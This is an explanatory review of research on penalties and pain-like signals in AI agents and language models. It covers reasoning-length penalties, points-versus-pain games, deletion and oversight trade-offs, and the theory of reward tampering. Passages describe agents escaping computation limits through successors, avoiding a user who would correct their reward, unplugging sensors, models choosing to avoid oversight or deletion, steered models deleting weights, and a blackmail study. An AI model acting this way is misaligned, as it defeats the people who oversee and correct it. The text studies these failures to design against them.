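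Several training methods vary the penalty on reasoning length during training. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reviews a method by Su and Cardie that adjusts the penalty to the model's current accuracy. The method in *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) starts with a bonus for length and later replaces it with a rising penalty, because a constant penalty shortens the reasoning before accuracy has stopped improving.

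A low solve rate can also mean that a question needs more thought or that it is beyond the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions that models could solve some of the time. On the hardest questions, accuracy stayed low however long the answer was, so a length penalty that shrinks as the solve rate falls is smallest where more thinking may help least. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) partly addresses this by relaxing the penalty only for correct answers to hard questions. Wrong answers receive the full penalty, though it applies only near the maximum length.

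Users can often set the level of effort. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered developers settings such as low, medium and high. The setting gives the model information about how much a correct answer matters to the user, which its training reward leaves out. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1 in training, the reward is the same whether the user is checking a bridge design or settling a bet. Choosing a higher setting acts like placing a higher value on the answer. But a user who picks one level for a mixed batch of questions still depends on the model to divide its effort among them.

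### Does a cost on thinking make an agent milder?

Some AI safety researchers worry about agents that pursue a goal so thoroughly that they exploit every flaw in how the goal is described. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that penalizing an agent for the computation it uses might make it settle for a good enough plan. The essay illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets, each printed with a random number between 0 and 1. A player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the highest.

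If the best ticket so far is x, the next one beats it with probability 1 − x, by an average of (1 − x) ÷ 2. The expected gain is therefore (1 − x)² ÷ 2, and the player should stop when that is no more than the ticket price c, which happens when

x ≥ 1 − √(2c)

When each ticket costs 0.02, the player stops at the first one worth at least 0.8. An agent that pays to examine each plan should behave the same way. It still maximizes its total, but it accepts an imperfect plan because searching has a cost. The essay adds that such an agent might switch itself off when further work would cost more than it gained, for example after solving the easier puzzles in a set.

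The argument depends on the cost being large relative to the value of the goal. If the best possible plan is worth V instead of 1, the agent stops at a fraction 1 − √(2c ÷ V) of the maximum, where c is the cost per plan. In every row below, c is 0.02.

| Value of the best plan | Agent accepts a plan worth at least | Average number of plans examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the maximum | 5 |
| 100 | 98% of the maximum | 50 |
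| 10,000 | 99.8% of the maximum | 500 |

An agent with a very valuable goal is therefore hardly mild. A designer could raise the penalty on computation in proportion to the goal's value, V, but would have to know V in advance. If the agent found a more valuable opportunity than the designer expected, it would search harder again.

The agent might also escape the charge by moving its thinking to another computer or building a successor that isn't subject to it. The essay argues that an agent is less likely to come across an escape if it accepts the first good-enough plan. This protection weakens as the goal's value, V, rises. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is an escape, and the agent accepts any escape it finds. The chance that it chooses one is about 0.5 per cent when V is 1, 5 per cent when V is 100 and 33 per cent when V is 10,000. The essay acknowledges that even a small constant chance at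 each step makes escape almost certain over time, and that an escaped agent would return to full-strength optimization.

A limit on computation would not rise with the value of the goal, but the agent could evade it in the same way. Neither a penalty nor a limit on computation controls what the chosen plan does. If a robot has to put out a small fire and the first adequate plan it finds is to flood the building, a high penalty on computation makes it less likely to look for a less destructive plan.

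## Language models choosing between points and stated pain

Developers apply a token penalty while training a language model, but a prompt can also describe a cost, for example by telling the model that the best move in a game will hurt. Picking that move does nothing to the model, so its choices show only how it treats a described cost that conflicts with its instructions. How a model treats such costs matters for assistants that have to weigh a person's discomfort against a goal.

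### A game with three numbers

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of this kind in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, modelling it on the trade-off experiments that biologists use as evidence of sentience in animals. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt sets the goal of maximising points but adds that picking 3 brings "a momentary feeling of pain". One version gives the pain a number from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst imaginable, and the other gives it one of eight labels, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

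The researchers tested nine models, all since replaced by newer ones, and ran each version of the prompt 50 times. In a control condition that didn't mention pain, all nine models picked 3 in all 50 runs, so they could follow the basic rules. The table gives the percentage of runs in which six of the models still picked 3 when it came with pain.

| Model | Pain 1 | Pain 3 | Pain 5 | Pain 8 | Pain 10 | "Extremely mild" | "Excruciating" |
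|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Command R+ | 98 | 98 | 86 | 10 | 0 | 86 | 98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1-405b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 68 | 100 | 100 |

On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the points when the stated pain was low and gave them up once it passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain at every intensity, and PaLM 2 accepted it once in 900 runs. LLaMA 3.1-405b took the points less often as the stated pain rose, but still took them in most runs at every level.

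### Several rules for each pattern

If a model treats each unit of pain as a loss of p points, picking 3 is worth 3 − p × pain and picking 2 is worth 2, so the model should pick 3 as long as the pain is below 1 ÷ p. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched between pains of 2 and 3, which fits a loss of between a third and a half of a point per unit. Command R+ switched between 5 and 6, which fits a loss of just under 0.2. Any loss above 1 would make a model avoid even the mildest pain on the scale, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did. A loss slightly below 0.1 would put LLaMA 3.1-405b's switch just past the end of the scale, and some randomness in its answers would explain why it gradually picked 3 less often before that point.

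Limits on pain would explain the models' choices just as well. A model with a pain limit of 2.5 would also switch its choice between pain levels 2 and 3, and a model that gave strict priority to avoiding pain would choose as Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

Picking 3 in this game always earned exactly one point more than picking 2, so the results can't distinguish a model that subtracts 0.4 points per unit of pain from one that refuses any pain above 2.5. An experimenter would have to vary the reward to tell them apart. If picking 3 earned 12 points, the first model would accept a pain of 5, since 12 − 0.4 × 5 = 10 is more than the 2 points for picking 2, while the second would still refuse.

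Keeling and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's choices to find the intensity of stated pain at which the model was equally likely to take or refuse the points. The steepness of the curve is a poorer measure of how the model weighs pain against points because it also depends on how randomly the model chooses, as it did for the people who chose between money and shocks.

### When the wording changes the pain

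A model that trades points against pain consistently should behave similarly whether the pain is rated in numbers or described in words, but several of these models did not. GPT-4o nearly always accepted a pain of 1 or 2 out of 10, yet it turned down "extremely mild" pain in 45 of 50 runs. LLaMA 3.1-405b took the points less often as the numerical rating rose, but it took them in every run with the verbal labels.

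Command R+ almost always refused "very intense" and "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain in 49 of 50 runs. Claude 3 Opus had a similar reversal, refusing to play at all in 38 runs when the pain was "extremely intense" but in only 4 when it was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models did not register "excruciating" as the top of the scale. If so, the fault is in the signal, as with the heat sensor that reads 2 instead of 4, and these results do not show how much weight the models give pain relative to points.

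Safety training could explain much of the avoidance. Developers train models to be harmless, and a model trained not to suggest dangerous acts may avoid any option that mentions pain. In some of its refusals, Claude 3 Opus wrote that it would not encourage self-harm even hypothetically. The results of a second experiment, in which picking 3 no longer brought pain and picking 2 brought pleasure, are consistent with this explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 chose the points over the pleasure almost every time. A model that has learned to avoid harm and otherwise do what the user asks will give up a point to avoid slight pain but not to gain intense pleasure.

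Comparing the same model before and after safety training would test this explanation directly. Better control prompts would also help. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) points out that such behavioral tests often lack matched controls without emotional content. A control prompt could warn of "a momentary feeling of blueness" ranked 7 out of 10. If a model also gave up points to avoid that, it would be reacting to the form of the warning and not to pain.

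### Deletion, shutdown and oversight

Pain may also be the wrong penalty to use with a machine that has no body. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced the pain with things that could happen to an AI system: reduced computing power, loss of its latest capabilities, shutdown, human oversight, or deletion of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 50 runs at each intensity from 0 to 10. At intensity 0, the control, the prompt mentioned the consequence but ruled it out.

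Six consequences and eight models make 48 combinations, which they sorted into four patterns.

| Pattern | Choices as intensity rises | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Large and smooth change | 1 (2.1%) |
| Threshold | Clear change, usually one sharp switch | 4 (8.3%) |
| Weak | Detectable change that fails the stricter tests | 17 (35.4%) |
| No trade-off | Little or no reliable change | 26 (54.2%) |

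Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that 26 of the combinations (54.2 per cent) have no detectable preference structure and that current models lack unified preferences. But a model that always takes the points despite the threat of oversight may give oversight little or no weight, which is a coherent preference. Seventeen of the 26 also come from the three oldest models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

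The "weak" group is also misleading because it includes some very large effects. When the threat was a loss of capabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices swung by 100 percentage points between intensities. This combination still counted as weak because the choices did not move steadily in one direction, and with 50 runs per intensity, a few stray answers can break such a pattern. The one adaptive case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to losing capabilities, is ambiguous. The prompt defined that scale by the length of a shutdown, so it is unclear whether the model was avoiding the loss of capabilities or the shutdown.

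The threat of deletion produced the sharpest switches from taking points to refusing them. The intensity scale gave the chance of deletion, with 10 meaning certainty. Claude Opus 4.1 took the points when the chance was zero and refused them as soon as there was any risk, which looks like a strict priority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 40 per cent chance of deletion for one extra point but refused a 50 per cent chance. If it was weighing expected losses, it treated deletion as a loss of between 2 and 2.5 points, which is strangely low for something permanent. It seems more likely that the model treated the threat as part of a game, or reacted to the halfway mark on the scale.

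A model might also avoid deletion only because a deleted player can't earn points in later rounds. To check, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, although oversight should have mattered less with no rounds left. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they count as partial support for the strategic explanation. But the slope of its response only changed from −0.20 to −0.16, and they used 10 runs per intensity instead of 50, so the result could have lost significance even if GPT-5 had behaved exactly as before.

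### Pricing somebody else's discomfort

An assistant that books appointments or travel has to put a price on its user's discomfort. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to accept or decline offers on a user's behalf, such as money for waiting an extra hour or taking an electric shock. By varying the payment and the inconvenience, they could estimate the payment at which each model accepted half the time.

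| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Food 60 minutes late | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |

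GPT-4o priced the shock at 28 times the price of an hour's wait, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet priced it at less than half the price of the wait, so the models disagree about more than the value of money. Yet in Keeling and colleagues' game, the two models gave up a point at almost the same level of pain. A model's threshold in one task is evidently a poor guide to the price it will use in another.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 both accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. Gemini accepted €0.20 for a single hour, which is consistent with a fixed hourly price. Llama's price for one hour was almost the same as for five, so its hourly price fell by about four fifths as the wait grew. Mixtral refused even €1,000 for a shock at 10 per cent of the user's tolerance, which looks more like a limit than a price.

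Small changes in the prompt also changed the prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for an hour's wait was €11.09 in English, €29.99 in Dutch and €6.74 when the user asked in the first person. Mixtral's rose from €7.95 to more than €1,000 in Dutch. In one case, adding or removing a single space changed Gemini's answer. Several models turned down free money, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, some with the explanation that the offer seemed suspicious. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering reduced or eliminated these refusals, but it also cut Mixtral's price for the hour to €0.55.

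None of these shifts reflects anything the user said about how much they mind waiting. Cedro and colleagues suggest that assistants could show alternatives or ask short follow-up questions. A designer could go further and store the user's own trade-offs outside the model, where a change of language would not affect them.

### Looking inside the model

Choices alone can't show whether a model represents the amount of pain and weighs it, or just avoids sentences that mention pain. To investigate this, Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model from Google. In the points game, the model avoided pain almost completely at every intensity, much like Gemini 1.5 Pro. But they could read the stated intensity from its internal activity, which therefore contained information about intensity that its choices didn't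 reveal. Keeling and colleagues had raised this possibility for the models that always avoided pain.

That finding is less impressive than it sounds, because the intensity is written in the prompt. A simple count of the prompt's words also carried much of the information, and Bianco and Shiller scored their method on the same prompts they had used to fit it. They got stronger evidence by changing the model's activity. They calculated the average difference between its activity on pleasure prompts and on pain prompts, then added varying amounts of that difference while the model processed the game. This shifted its preference between 2 and 3, so such activity can influence the choice. To show that the model normally uses it as a cost, researchers would need to find the same internal quantity behind "7 out of 10", "intense" and other wordings, and show that removing it makes the model go back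 to taking the points.

An internal pattern that researchers associate with pain may not work as a cost. Tagliabue and colleagues extracted such a pattern from 25 open models by contrasting sentences about pain with sentences about fear, anger and other topics. When they added it to Qwen 2.5 models, the models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without it. They did this even when the button offered no relief. One model, given a choice between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. An agent trying to escape pain has no reason to prefer the harmful button, and Tagliabue and colleagues think the pattern mostly disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm.

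In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) argues that existing studies do not adequately separate pleasure-like and pain-like states from preferences, value judgements or role-play. An actor can keep track of a character's pain without feeling any. A state that plays the role of pain should make the system try to stop or avoid whatever triggers it, and try harder as the state intensifies. Williams finds little evidence of this in the studies he reviews. In one, Anthropic researchers found that adding either a "happy" or a "sad" pattern to Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it less likely to blackmail someone, so the effect did not depend only on whether the emotion was positive or negative.

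*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) comes closer to such a test by leaving the cost out of the text. The model first writes short passages about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then run the finished text through the model again, adding a positive or negative pattern to its activity only during the passages about one zone. They switch the pattern off before asking the model to choose which zone to continue in. The text is the same in every condition, and only the stored results of the earlier processing differ. In five of seven open models, a negative pattern made the model less likely to choose that zone and a positive pattern made it more likely, in proportion to the pattern's strength.

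In the one model family whose training stages they compared, the effect was almost absent before the model learned to follow instructions. It emerged mainly during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The effect was about as strong when the passages described another person's visit, and it carried over to the model's predictions about someone who had never been to either zone. The model seems to have stored the pattern as a fact about the place, much as a robot might mark a corridor as hot on a map that other robots use.

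The zones earned no points, so the experiment cannot show how much of a goal the model would give up to avoid the bad one. A version that awarded points for entering the bad zone, and varied both the number of points and the strength of the pattern, could show whether the model applies a fixed exchange rate or has a limit. At a fixed rate, doubling the strength would double the points needed to make the model indifferent between entering and staying out. If the model has a limit, no number of points would be enough above a certain strength.

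## When the agent can silence, ignore or be trapped by the signal

The language models in the zone experiments could escape the negative pattern only by avoiding the zone. An agent with access to its own hardware and software may also be able to disable a sensor or give its readings less weight. The opposite danger is that an agent avoids pain so thoroughly that it never finds out an injury has healed.

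### Unplugging the sensor

Suppose the robot with two corridors can unplug its heat sensor with an effort of 1. Pain and effort each have a weight of 1. The heat does 4 units of damage, and a working sensor reads 4.

| What the robot minimises | Cool corridor | Hot corridor | Unplug, then hot corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading plus effort | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Predicted damage plus effort | 5 | 6 | 7 |

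The first robot unplugs the sensor and walks through the heat. The second takes the cool corridor, because it predicts the same damage whether or not the sensor records it. For the second robot, unplugging is actually worse than 7, because the robot would also miss warnings on later trips.

A limit on a sensor's reading gives no protection, because the agent can meet it by unplugging the sensor, which then reads 0. Maass's ceiling on felt strain has the same weakness. So does any pain that is only a command to reduce the pain itself, because taking a painkiller satisfies that command.

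AI safety researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the reward function works as built but measures the wrong thing. A designer can fix the familiar kind by measuring something better, but preventing wireheading requires an architecture that gives the agent no control over its reward signal.

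### Tying the reward to the body

Locking the sensor away may not stop an agent from silencing its pain signal, since a capable enough agent may find a way around the lock. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They distinguish changing the reward function, such as setting the penalty for pain to zero, from corrupting its input, such as unplugging the sensor.

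The standard remedy for an agent silencing its own signal, traced to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent score every imagined future with its current reward function. Suppose the robot can set its weight on pain to zero for an effort of 1. If it scores the hot corridor with the new weight, the total cost is 1 + 2 = 3. If it uses the current weight, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The change then only adds 1 to the cost, so the robot leaves the weight alone.

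This creates a new problem if the robot also foresees how a change would affect its later behavior. Suppose the owner wants to raise the price from 1 to 3. The robot would then turn down parcels that are worth carrying at today's price, so it now has a reason to avoid its owner. In a grid world that Everitt and colleagues describe, the reward function mistakenly favors rocks over diamonds until the agent passes a user who corrects it. An agent that foresees the effect of the correction walks around the user and gathers rocks.

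The proposed alternative is an agent that plans as if its present reward function will control all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user's correction takes effect and the agent gathers diamonds. For the same reason, it does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents, so a designer has to decide whether accepting correction or preventing accidental changes matters more.

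Neither version stops the robot from unplugging its sensor, because doing so makes the reading false without changing the penalty for damage. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss applying the reward function to the agent's estimate of the world instead of to the latest reading. A robot that has unplugged its sensor still remembers that the corridor was hot, so it estimates damage of 4.

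But the estimate has to stay accurate. If the robot's world model learns only to predict sensor readings, and the sensor stays unplugged, the model can stop tracking heat without making any prediction errors. Some later observation must be able to reveal the heat or the damage, such as a monthly inspection or a measurement of a motor's electrical resistance, which rises with temperature. The need for outside evidence is general. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that no agent can avoid the problem of corrupted rewards without some assumption about how the reward goes wrong, and recommends cross-checking rewards where possible.

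### A button that resets the need

These arguments concern what an agent has reason to do, but *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows that a learning agent can fail even when its reward favors doing the task. The agent earns up to 1 point for picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. It also has three needs: to see new things, to grasp objects and to open doors. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, it receives a homeostatic reward for relieving them. Each need starts at 0.5, and the drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75. The rewards for relief add up to the fall in drive, so no policy can earn more than 0.75 from them in an episode.

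Metoyer then added a button that sets all three needs to zero. Because the relief is capped, the agent does best by pressing the button once or twice and still reaching the goal. The best such route returned at least 1.46 points on all 200 layouts.

The agents did not learn this. They solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The failed agents collected about 0.7 points, nearly all that the needs could provide, and wandered until time ran out. Their actions were close to random, and in some settings they pressed the button less often than chance. The button therefore seems to have stopped them from learning the task more than it led them to tamper. This may be partly because a reset need gives no reward for picking up the key, which removes the hint that leads to the door. But the missing hint can't fully explain the failures, because 11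 of 20 agents with no needs solved the task, compared with 1 of 20 in the matching setting with the button.

A small charge for pressing the button solved the problem.

| Charge per press | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button, seven of the successful agents still pressed it at least once per episode, and learning was slower than without a button. A penalty also works only for tampering that the designer has thought of and can detect, so it suits a simulated button better than tampering that a robot discovers for itself, such as cooling its heat sensor with a wet cloth.

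*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) warns more broadly that internal signals can become goals, and that an agent may put its own stability ahead of the people it serves. It proposes keeping the variables that monitor the body separate from the policy that chooses actions. In the robot, the planner may read the heat estimate but may not change how the monitor computes it. A robot that values an intact body won't unplug its sensor, but it may still put its own stability first and refuse work its owner wants done if its penalty for damage is too high.

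### Ignoring an honest reading

An agent can leave the sensor alone and still disregard it, if it or its goal can lower the weight on pain. Suppose only the hot corridor is open, and the weight on pain falls as the parcel's value V rises, according to the rule 10 ÷ V for any parcel worth more than 10. With an effort of 2, the robot goes in when

V > (10 ÷ V) × pain + 2

which happens when V is above 1 + √(1 + 10 × pain). The table gives the parcel value above which the robot enters.

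| Pain | Weight fixed at 1 | Weight of 10 ÷ V | Same rule, but never below 0.5 | Robot picks its own weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 | 21 | 22 | 2 |
| 400 | 402 | 64 | 202 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 4,002 | 201 | 2,002 | 2 |

A valuable enough parcel outweighs the pain in every column. But under the falling weight, a hundredfold increase in pain raises the required value less than tenfold, because the parcel's value both adds to the benefit and reduces the weight on the damage. A minimum weight of 0.5 makes the required value rise in proportion to pain again. If the robot chooses its own weight to maximise its score, it chooses zero, and pain has no influence.

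It therefore matters who sets the weight. If a designer fixes it at the factory, no later goal can change it, but the designer can't know how each robot will wear. A fixed rule can adjust the weight as conditions change, but the rule's input often comes from the agent's own behavior. If the weight depends on the stated value of the parcel, for example, anyone who wants a rush job can mark every parcel urgent. The fear weight that depends on surprise has a related problem, because it fades for dangers that the agent predicts well.

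A learned controller does what its training rewards. Balduzzi shows this in a simulated body that has to forage for energy and repair its tissue, and that learns how to adjust its activity when injured. When training rewarded the condition of the energy reserve and the tissue, the body learned to guard the injured part and rest, and it rested more when repairs took more energy. It also lost less tissue than an untrained body. When training instead rewarded the body's overall responsiveness, including the part that the pain response controls, the body learned to become more active when injured. On Balduzzi's theory, the injury then feels good at first. But the energy reserve soon collapsed and the tissue was lost.

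In another version, Balduzzi let hunger change the pain response by an amount set through learning. All ten simulated bodies learned to rest less when hungry and injured, and lost more tissue as a result. This can be reasonable, because a starving body that rests may run out of energy. Training counted both energy and tissue, which gave the controller an incentive to balance them. Learning only from completed deliveries would not provide that incentive.

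The last candidate for setting the weight is the operator, who may know things the robot doesn't, such as that a parcel contains medicine. But an operator who earns a bonus for each delivery and doesn't pay for motors gains by setting the weight close to zero. The robot must also accept the operator's changes, which brings back the problem of an agent avoiding its owner. Everitt and colleagues describe another option, in which the agent treats the right reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent then has an incentive to seek better evidence and gains nothing by editing its reward function. However, it may ignore a genuine correction if its designer gave it a poor model of how people make corrections.

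Lowering the weight on a damage signal should leave the reading itself intact, whoever controls the weight. Seymour points out that this is hard for animals because their withdrawal responses branch off early in the pain pathway. To suppress those responses, the brain may have to suppress the incoming signal too, and so risk losing the information it carries. Seymour thinks animals partly avoid this problem by having separate pathways for how bad a pain is and what it is like. A robot can preserve the reading more simply by recording it in full in its damage log before the planner applies any weight.

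### Pain that outlasts the injury

An agent that has an accurate sensor and weighs pain sensibly can still go wrong, because checking an injury may itself hurt. *Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) models a person who does not know whether an injured body part has healed. The person can be active, rest, probe the injury (for example, by putting weight on the leg), or wait.

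| Action | Value if injured | Value if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Be active | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probe | −4 | 0 |
| Wait | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The episode ends when the agent chooses to be active or to rest. If it probes or waits, it gets a noisy reading and chooses again. Let b be the probability the agent assigns to being injured. The agent updates b after each reading using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence. In the model, b represents the lasting ache of an injury. The sharp pain of a probe is its expected cost, 4 × b, so even a healthy agent feels some pain from probing if it suspects an injury.

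When b is 0.5, being active has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 400 = −150, and resting has one of 0. An agent that knew the truth would get 100 either way. Information is therefore worth up to 100, while a probe lowers the agent's payoff by 2 on average. This is why it makes sense to prod a sore ankle. The agent keeps probing until it is confident enough to be active or to rest.

Probing is also much more informative than waiting. When the agent probes, the average readings for an injured and a healthy body are 15 units apart, with a standard deviation of 15. When it waits, they are 5 units apart, with a standard deviation of 30. If a probe gives exactly the average healthy reading, b falls from 50 per cent to 38 per cent. If waiting gives exactly its average healthy reading, b falls only to 49.7 per cent.

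The agent can get trapped when probing hurts more. Mahajan and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes in which the body had already healed but the agent was still unsure whether it had. When the penalty for probing while injured was 4, the agent probed, its belief in the injury faded, and it usually returned to activity. When the penalty was 16, the agent preferred to wait. Its belief hardly changed, so in the model's terms the ache persisted without an injury, and more episodes ended in needless rest.

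How easily an agent falls into this trap depends on the penalty for waiting. By the usual measure of information, one reading from probing is as informative as about 36 from waiting. At 0.5 each, those 36 readings would carry a total penalty of 18, more than the 16 for a single probe when the agent is certain it is injured. The paper lists the 0.5 penalty among its values but describes this experiment as if waiting had no penalty, and the result makes more sense if it had none.

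An injured agent that starts out nearly sure it is healthy goes through more painful probing before it accepts that it is injured, while a healthy agent that starts out nearly sure it is injured takes longer to recover its confidence. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the values rather arbitrarily and have not yet fitted the model to patients or animals. The model also keeps the body's state fixed within an episode, so it leaves out healing and the risk that probing makes an injury worse.

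In the model, neither a fixed weight on pain nor a pain limit prevents this failure in a robot, and a limit can make it permanent. If a probe can cause 16 units of pain and b is 0.5, its expected pain is 8, so a robot with a pain limit of 3 is not allowed to test its joint, however much it would gain from knowing. The designer can instead make the test less painful, for example by having the robot turn a suspect joint slowly with no load, or can set a separate pain limit for inspections. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* applies the idea of inferring damage to a robot that detects faults when its movements differ from what it has learned to expect.

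### An alarm that never stops

*Exploration Through Introspection*, by Michael Petrowski and Milica Gašić, describes agents whose belief about whether they are in pain is wrong from the start. Each agent searches a 7-by-7 grid for food and earns 1 point for every step it spends at the food. It learns from its "well-being", a measure of how well things are going minus a weight times its belief that it is in pain. It updates the belief after each step, treating the step as painful if things went badly and harmless otherwise.

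| Assumption behind the belief | Normal | Chronic |
|---|---|---|
| Pain continues to the next step | 30% | 80% |
| Pain begins when there was none | 20% | 70% |
| Painful observation when in pain | 80% | 60% |
| Painful observation when not in pain | 10% | 60% |

The normal belief settles at about 5 per cent during a run of harmless steps and 75 per cent during a run of painful ones. The chronic belief starts at 78 per cent and stays there whatever the agent observes, because the agent treats painful observations as equally likely in both states. In effect, a chronic agent subtracts the same amount from its reward at every step.

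This constant alarm did not make the agents worse at finding food. In one test, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps of an agent's 5,000-step lifetime. The table gives the number of steps the best agent of each kind spent on food, averaged over 300 runs.

| What else the agent's well-being includes | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
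| Food and whether results beat expectations | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Comparison with a fixed aspiration | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |

When the food stayed in one place, the normal and chronic agents that learned from food alone did about equally well, and both beat the agent without pain.

The bottom row suggests why a constant alarm helps. Agents that measured results against a fixed aspiration, which also subtracts a constant from every step, gained almost nothing from pain. If an agent's estimates start at zero, as they usually do, a constant penalty makes everything it has tried look worse than what it hasn't, so it keeps exploring. A designer could get the same effect from optimistic starting estimates. The chronic belief was also risky, since among all the settings tried for agents in the middle row, some with chronic pain did worst.

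The best chronic agent in the top row multiplied food by 0.7 and pain by 0.9. Its well-being was 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0, on food and about −0.7 everywhere else. Food therefore brought it relief but no positive well-being, a pattern Petrowski and Gašić compare to addiction. For an engineer, the more practical worry is that a pain signal that is stuck on can raise the score. A team that chose its robot by deliveries alone might pick one whose pain signal no longer carries any information about damage.

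### When to act before weighing

Some damage happens too fast for a robot to weigh costs before acting, which is why robots have reflexes like those described earlier. As Babayeva and colleagues recount, Kuehn and Haddadin built an artificial robot nervous system in 2017. Its simulated neurons turned collisions into pulses, and the severity of the "pain" determined which of several reflexes the robot used. Vorndamme and colleagues later built a controller that overrides the robot's normal movement in a collision. It chooses between reflexes that preserve the task, relax it or abandon it, so a robot can continue a delivery after a light collision. Feng and Zeng's network responds to anticipated injury as well as actual injury.

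Babayeva and colleagues had 15 volunteers touch their robot arm to find out what kind of withdrawal people prefer. One reflex always made the same movement, another copied how a human arm withdraws from a touch at that spot, and the third moved the touched pad straight back. The volunteers most often picked the fixed movement as the safest-feeling and most natural. They judged the straight retreat the most appropriate response to touch, and the imitation of human reflexes did not rank first on any measure. The sample was small, so this is only a hint that bystanders value a reflex they can predict.

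In *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much time a reflex can save a robot. They put a chip with a fixed threshold beside the robot's touch sensor, and the chip triggered the motor directly when something pressed in too far. The finger started to move 28.3 milliseconds after contact on average, compared with 169.9 milliseconds when a separate computer processed the touch. The human withdrawal reflex takes 65 to 137 milliseconds. The slower system used a different sensor, so where the processing happened may not explain the whole difference. If a pin advances at 10 centimetres a second, it travels 2.8 millimetres in the shorter time and 17 in the longer one, so it would get through a skin 5 millimetres thick before the slower finger moved, but not before the faster one did.

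That speed is worth having if unnecessary withdrawals do less harm than waiting would. Suppose the signal from a robot's skin passes its threshold 100 times in a month, and 20 of those contacts are dangerous. Waiting for the planner adds 10 units of harm to each dangerous contact, or 200 in total. A reflex avoids this but also withdraws from the 80 harmless contacts. If each false alarm does 1 unit of harm, the reflex does 80 in total and is the better choice. If the robot is lifting a patient and each sudden withdrawal does 30 units of harm, the false alarms do 2,400, and the robot should wait for the planner or use a reflex that keeps hold of the patient.

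The robot can make that choice before anything touches it. When it picks up the patient, its planner can switch from a reflex that pulls the arm away to one that stops the arm and holds it still. But a planner that can turn reflexes off altogether has the same power as one that can set the weight on pain to zero, and it may turn them off to deliver an urgent parcel. It is safer to let the planner choose only from a short list of reflexes the designer has approved, with no option to turn them all off.
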